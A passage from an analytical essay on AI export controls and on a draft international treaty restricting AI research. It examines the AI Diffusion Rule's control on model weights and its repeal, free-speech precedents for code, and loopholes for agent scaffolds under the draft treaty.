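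The same operators could sell access to models over the internet, so a customer barred from receiving the weights could still run the model in the best scaffold available. Operators could also fine-tune a controlled model outside the partner countries, using up to 25% of its original training operations, but nothing limited how much effort anyone put into a scaffold. For a model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the fine-tuning limit was $5 \times 10^{25}$.

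The rule exempted published weights, and also unpublished ones that were no better than the best published model. If $C_{\text{pub}}$ is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as that one, the control applied only above

$$\max\left(10^{26},\ C_{\text{pub}}\right)$$

operations. There is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download an equally good one. But this also meant that a foreign company could free American models from control by publishing a strong model of its own. ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* reports that in July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which scored about three points below the strongest closed model on one index. Under the 2025 rule, that release might have freed all but a few closed models.

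The rule compared models by their average score on widely used benchmarks, and exporters could classify their own models. Since scores depend partly on the scaffold, a company that wanted to avoid the control had a reason to test its own model in a plain scaffold and the published model it was compared with in a strong one. So scaffolds could have affected which weights were controlled, though nobody needed a licence to export scaffolds.

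### Withdrawal and replacement

Companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, but it took no formal step to do so for at least another year. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026).

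The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters of chips and advanced model weights to keep checking their transactions against a rule that officials had promised not to enforce. One reason was that the government has five years to bring a case.

The Commerce Department seems to have formally repealed the whole rule in November 2026, according to the investment newsletter article *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026). The new rule that took effect on November 19 is about chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it restores earlier licence requirements and adds requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American companies there. It also requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies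 headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The control on weights presumably ended with the repeal, and nothing seems to have replaced it. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* noted in 2025 that officials had not specifically said what would happen to the control. General policy has since moved away from requiring licences for models. ComplexDiscovery points out that an executive order of June 2026 expressly does not authorise mandatory licences for developing or releasing them.

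The November rule may still affect improvement loops. If a Chinese company rents thousands of advanced chips in Malaysia so that its agents can test training methods, the data centre will probably need a licence, whatever driver the company uses. Officials don't have to define or inspect a driver. But the rule would have much less effect on a scaffold that runs on a few chips or on a model that someone else hosts.

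### Published code and free speech

American export rules generally don't apply to software that anyone can get and pass on freely. The rules on intrusion tools and on model weights both kept this exclusion, and the weights rule specified that nothing in its conditions for data centres should prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code". As a result, a company may need a licence to send a tool to one foreign customer but not to make it freely available to everyone, which can look perverse.

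*The Open Weight Paradox* argues that such exemptions made the control on weights largely symbolic. That criticism would be fair for a similar control on scaffolds, but it is overstated for weights.

Companies that spend $100 million or more training a model rarely want to give away its weights, and governments also worry that unpublished weights will be stolen or sold privately. A scaffold costs far less to make, and many developers publish theirs, as Karpathy did with autoresearch, so an exemption for published scaffolds would leave little to control.

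Congress could try to remove the exemption, but the courts might not allow it. In the 1990s the government did not apply the exemption to encryption software and required a licence even to post it online. Daniel Bernstein, who had devised an encryption method as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish its source code. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the code was speech and that the licensing system gave officials too much discretion over it. The court then withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the ruling never became binding precedent.

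The second case, *Junger v. Daley*, is the stronger precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. Officials let him export a printed book chapter that contained such code, but required a licence for the same code in electronic form. In 2000 another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But code also makes computers do things, and the court said the government may regulate that function if it has a substantial interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

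Scaffolds would probably get more protection than weights under this reasoning. People read and discuss source code, and the instructions in a system prompt or in autoresearch's driver are ordinary English. Nobody can read an idea directly from billions of weights, though a court might still find some expression in publishing them. A law against running a driver without supervision would be easier to defend than one requiring a licence to publish it, because the first regulates conduct. The objection to a publishing licence would apply even more strongly to restrictions on publishing AI research.

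### Where the comparison fails

An export control can delay a recipient only until it builds the item itself or finds another supplier. Reproducing the weights of a leading model could take months of work and a very large number of chips, while an automatic search could produce a scaffold in a few hours. A foreign customer that can still query a strong model over the internet can have that model write the scaffold the control was meant to withhold.

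Buyers of commercial surveillance systems depend on the supplier for updates and support, so refusing a licence can hurt them even after delivery. Some scaffolds come with a similar service, but most are fairly short, general-purpose code that a competent programmer can rewrite. Two scaffolds can also do the same job with no code in common, so customs officers would find it hard to recognise a controlled one.

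Export law also applies only to transfers. A laboratory in California that runs a driver on its own machines exports nothing, even if the driver quickly improves the next model. The main exception is that showing controlled source code or know-how to a foreign employee can count as an export, even inside the United States. The 2025 rule exempted permanent employees of companies from the United States and its partner countries. Without such an exemption, a control on drivers would restrict which of the laboratory's researchers could read the code, but would not stop the laboratory from running it.

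## A draft treaty that restricts AI research

A draft treaty from November 2025 would restrict research into better AI methods as well as the training of large models. It would therefore apply to a laboratory that improves its own models in-house, which export controls do not. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the full text with a commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe. They offer the text as an example and concede that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign it.

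### The limits on training

Those two countries would form an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and a technical body under it would run the system from day to day. Other countries would join later. The limits on training are low:

| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to $10^{22}$ | No oversight |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Advance report; approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
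| More than $10^{24}$ | Banned |
| More than $10^{23}$, after a model's main training | Banned |

The last row also covers any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. The general ban begins at a hundredth of SB 53's threshold and a tenth of the EU's. It would rule out a new model like gpt-oss-120b, which took about $5 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. People could keep using the models they already have, and the technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

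To enforce the ban, governments would move every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ operations and about two years to perform $10^{24}$, so it would be hard to break the ban with a small unmonitored cluster.

### Why limit research as well?

Scher and colleagues think that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with anything like current methods, and that even a 10% chance would justify a halt. They don't fully defend the first claim, but they cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. Nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, so they want a low limit on training in place before such a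 model exists.

But a model's abilities depend on its training methods as well as on computing power. According to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. To give the same assurance after $t$ years, the largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink to

$$\frac{16}{3^t}$$

The limit would fall to about 0.6 of a single H100 after three years. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit would reach home computers in about four years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. They conclude that research has to stop too, although they call restricting it "normally a bad idea".

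The treaty's drafters also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. The technical body would have time to lower its limits if progress were steady, but it might get no warning of a jump like that. A different approach to AI might also need very few chips from the start.

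Newer figures suggest that efficiency improves more than threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, though cheaper chips and competition may explain part of that. METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. If efficiency gains had sped up equally, the yearly factor would be $3^2 = 9$, and the limit would reach home computers in about two years. This comparison is loose because METR measured benchmark scores, which also depend on how much compute a company uses.

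All these rates come from conditions in which companies can test ideas in enormous training runs. A ceiling of $10^{24}$ operations would probably slow progress even without a research ban, because some methods save more computation at larger scales. A fixed limit would therefore probably remain effective for longer than the threefold trend implies, but not indefinitely.

### What Article VIII restricts

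The article on research applies to work that would "materially advance toward ASI [artificial superintelligence] or undermine verification". It lists better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities or dramatically cut the compute it needs. It also lists ways to spread training across many small sites, better ways to make AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or a robot for one task, is exempt if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

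A division of the technical body, with a representative from each member country, would sort restricted research into "controlled" and "banned". Governments would monitor controlled research and open it to the division's review. Nobody could fund, host, teach or publish banned research. The division could revise what each category covered as the field changed. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could make a revision immediately, but it would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

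The words "significantly" and "dramatically" have no numerical thresholds, which is a problem because much progress comes in small steps. A hundred improvements of 1.1% each compound to a threefold gain. Autoresearch's gains also came from many small changes. If the division judged each result separately, it would allow the small gains to accumulate, which the treaty is supposed to prevent. It would probably have to ban whole lines of research instead, making the restrictions less narrow than Scher and colleagues hope.

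### Scaffolds, prompt optimizers and inference

The draft's definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes "methods that do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". This exclusion would exempt most scaffolds and any program that searches for better prompts if Article VIII used the defined term, but it does not.

The draft treaty refers to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems", which seems to leave out scaffolds, prompt optimizers and inference methods (ways of running a model after training). However, its list begins with "includes", so it may not be complete. The commentary says the prohibition would have to cover advances in "the algorithms used in pre-training, post-training, and inference". Elsewhere, the commentary says new prompting methods might make an old model perform much better, but it calls only for the technical body to watch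 for them and adjust the rules if necessary.

Scaffolds and prompt optimizers would probably be legal when the treaty took effect, but the status of inference methods is unclear. The division could restrict any of them later. The compute limits wouldn't apply to them, because a "training run" has to optimize a model's parameters. A search like the Darwin Gödel Machine's would count as zero operations toward those limits, however long it ran.

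### Two publications

Suppose a researcher finds a way to train general-purpose models with a fifth of the usual compute. A permitted run of $10^{24}$ operations could then produce a model as good as one that now takes $5 \times 10^{24}$. This is clearly restricted research. If the division bans it, the researcher can't publish the paper, a university can't teach the method and a website can't host the code. Someone who made the discovery by accident could report it through a secure channel that each government would have to set up. Inspectors would also reject the method for any monitored run until the technical body added it to the list of approved techniques.

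Suppose a programmer publishes a general-purpose scaffold with a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On the tasks used to measure the gain, it improves an agent as much as the new training method would. Yet the programmer could probably publish it legally, because it involves no training. It would also work immediately on existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed $10^{24}$ operations by mid-2025, whereas the training method helps only when someone trains a model with it. By the time the division decided to restrict the scaffold, thousands of people might have copies.

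There is some reason to treat training methods and scaffolds differently, because better training methods can build on one another over many generations of models, while fixed weights may limit what a scaffold can add. But if the treaty stopped most training, scaffolds and inference methods would become the main legal way to make agents more capable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, citing OpenAI's reasoning models, which improve by doing more computation when they answer, as an early sign that progress may come to depend less on large training runs.

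### Research on ordinary computers

A government can find a large data centre by its power use, but a new training method may start as a few lines of code. The draft therefore relies mostly on watching people. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in related fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, follow where they worked and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and asylum.

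Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Inspectors of monitored training runs could also look for unfamiliar techniques, which would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape notice, especially if the researchers worked on an alternative to current methods.

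A night of autoresearch uses less than a three-hundredth of the operations that would make a run reportable. A modest discovery made this way does little harm until someone uses it in a large run, which is much harder to hide. But if a secret method needed only a tenth of the compute, 16 unmonitored H100s could match today's $10^{24}$-operation models in about ten weeks instead of two years.

Watching people also works less well once AI does much of the research, as Claude has begun to do at Anthropic. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a published model with roughly a trillion weights at one byte each, and nobody would monitor what its agents did. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to advance superintelligence much by doing research. They warned that if AI could automate a large part of AI research,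 governments would also have to control how people use models, with "more invasive measures". The draft concentrates on preventing training, so this objection has become stronger since they wrote it.

### The cost to science and safety work

Scher and colleagues expect the treaty to do negligible damage outside AI, because it exempts research on applications and lets people keep using existing models. That seems too optimistic. Google could keep using AlphaEvolve to search for mathematical constructions, but AlphaEvolve relies on general-purpose Gemini models, and the treaty would stop Google from training a much better one. Scher and colleagues accept in the draft's commentary that the world would give up some benefits of more capable AI, possibly for decades.

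Safety research is supposed to gain from the extra time, but its legal position is uncertain. The technical body can exempt safety evaluations from the training limits, but Article VIII's exemption for applications doesn't mention safety research. As under SB 27, the hard cases would be projects that make a model both safer and more capable, and the division would have to decide which effect mattered more. An explicit exemption would help, but companies could abuse it.

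Some people think a short pause would be enough because AI could soon do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems might be unable to solve the problem quickly, and that systems capable enough to solve it might already be dangerous. This is a good reason not to depend on automated safety research, but it doesn't show that decades without better models would produce a solution.

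A ban on publishing would also face the free-speech objections that American courts raised to export licences for code. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule, so whether such secrecy is constitutional remains unsettled. The comparison also makes the treaty look better than it is, because building a bomb takes rare nuclear material as well as knowledge, while anyone who learns a training method needs only chips to use it.

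### The incentive to cheat

A country that secretly continued its research could gain a decisive lead. Let $p$ be its government's estimate of the chance that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, $L$ the loss if it does and $G$ the gain if it doesn't. If other countries would detect the cheating with probability $d$ and impose a cost $S$, cheating looks worthwhile roughly when

$$(1-p)\,G > p\,L + d\,S$$

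$d$ is high for a huge data centre but may be close to zero for a small research group, in which case only the government's belief in the danger keeps it from cheating. Abecassis, one of the drafters, compares the agreement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals against a common threat. The comparison depends on both governments seeing the same threat. If one of them thinks $p$ is tiny, it has a reason to sign the treaty and cheat.

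The council's rules make this worse because they require consensus for a short-notice inspection of a suspected site. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of their own laboratories, and presumably also a finding that they had broken the treaty. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learns.

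The draft treaty also authorises members to act without the council's prior approval. They could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb facilities that were working toward superintelligence. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression. The threat of attack might deter a small country, but attacking a nuclear power could start a war worse than many of the violations it was meant to stop. Even if bombing destroyed the chips, researchers could still use any training method they had already copied.

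A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Scher and colleagues concede that such barriers may fail, as they did when North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme.

Governments could prepare for a halt without committing themselves to one. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) outlines the technical measures that would give them the option. MIRI suggests that the United States and China begin by tracking chips within their own borders and promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then tell each other about major training runs. Binding limits on research would come only after the two countries had tested ways to check each other's compliance.
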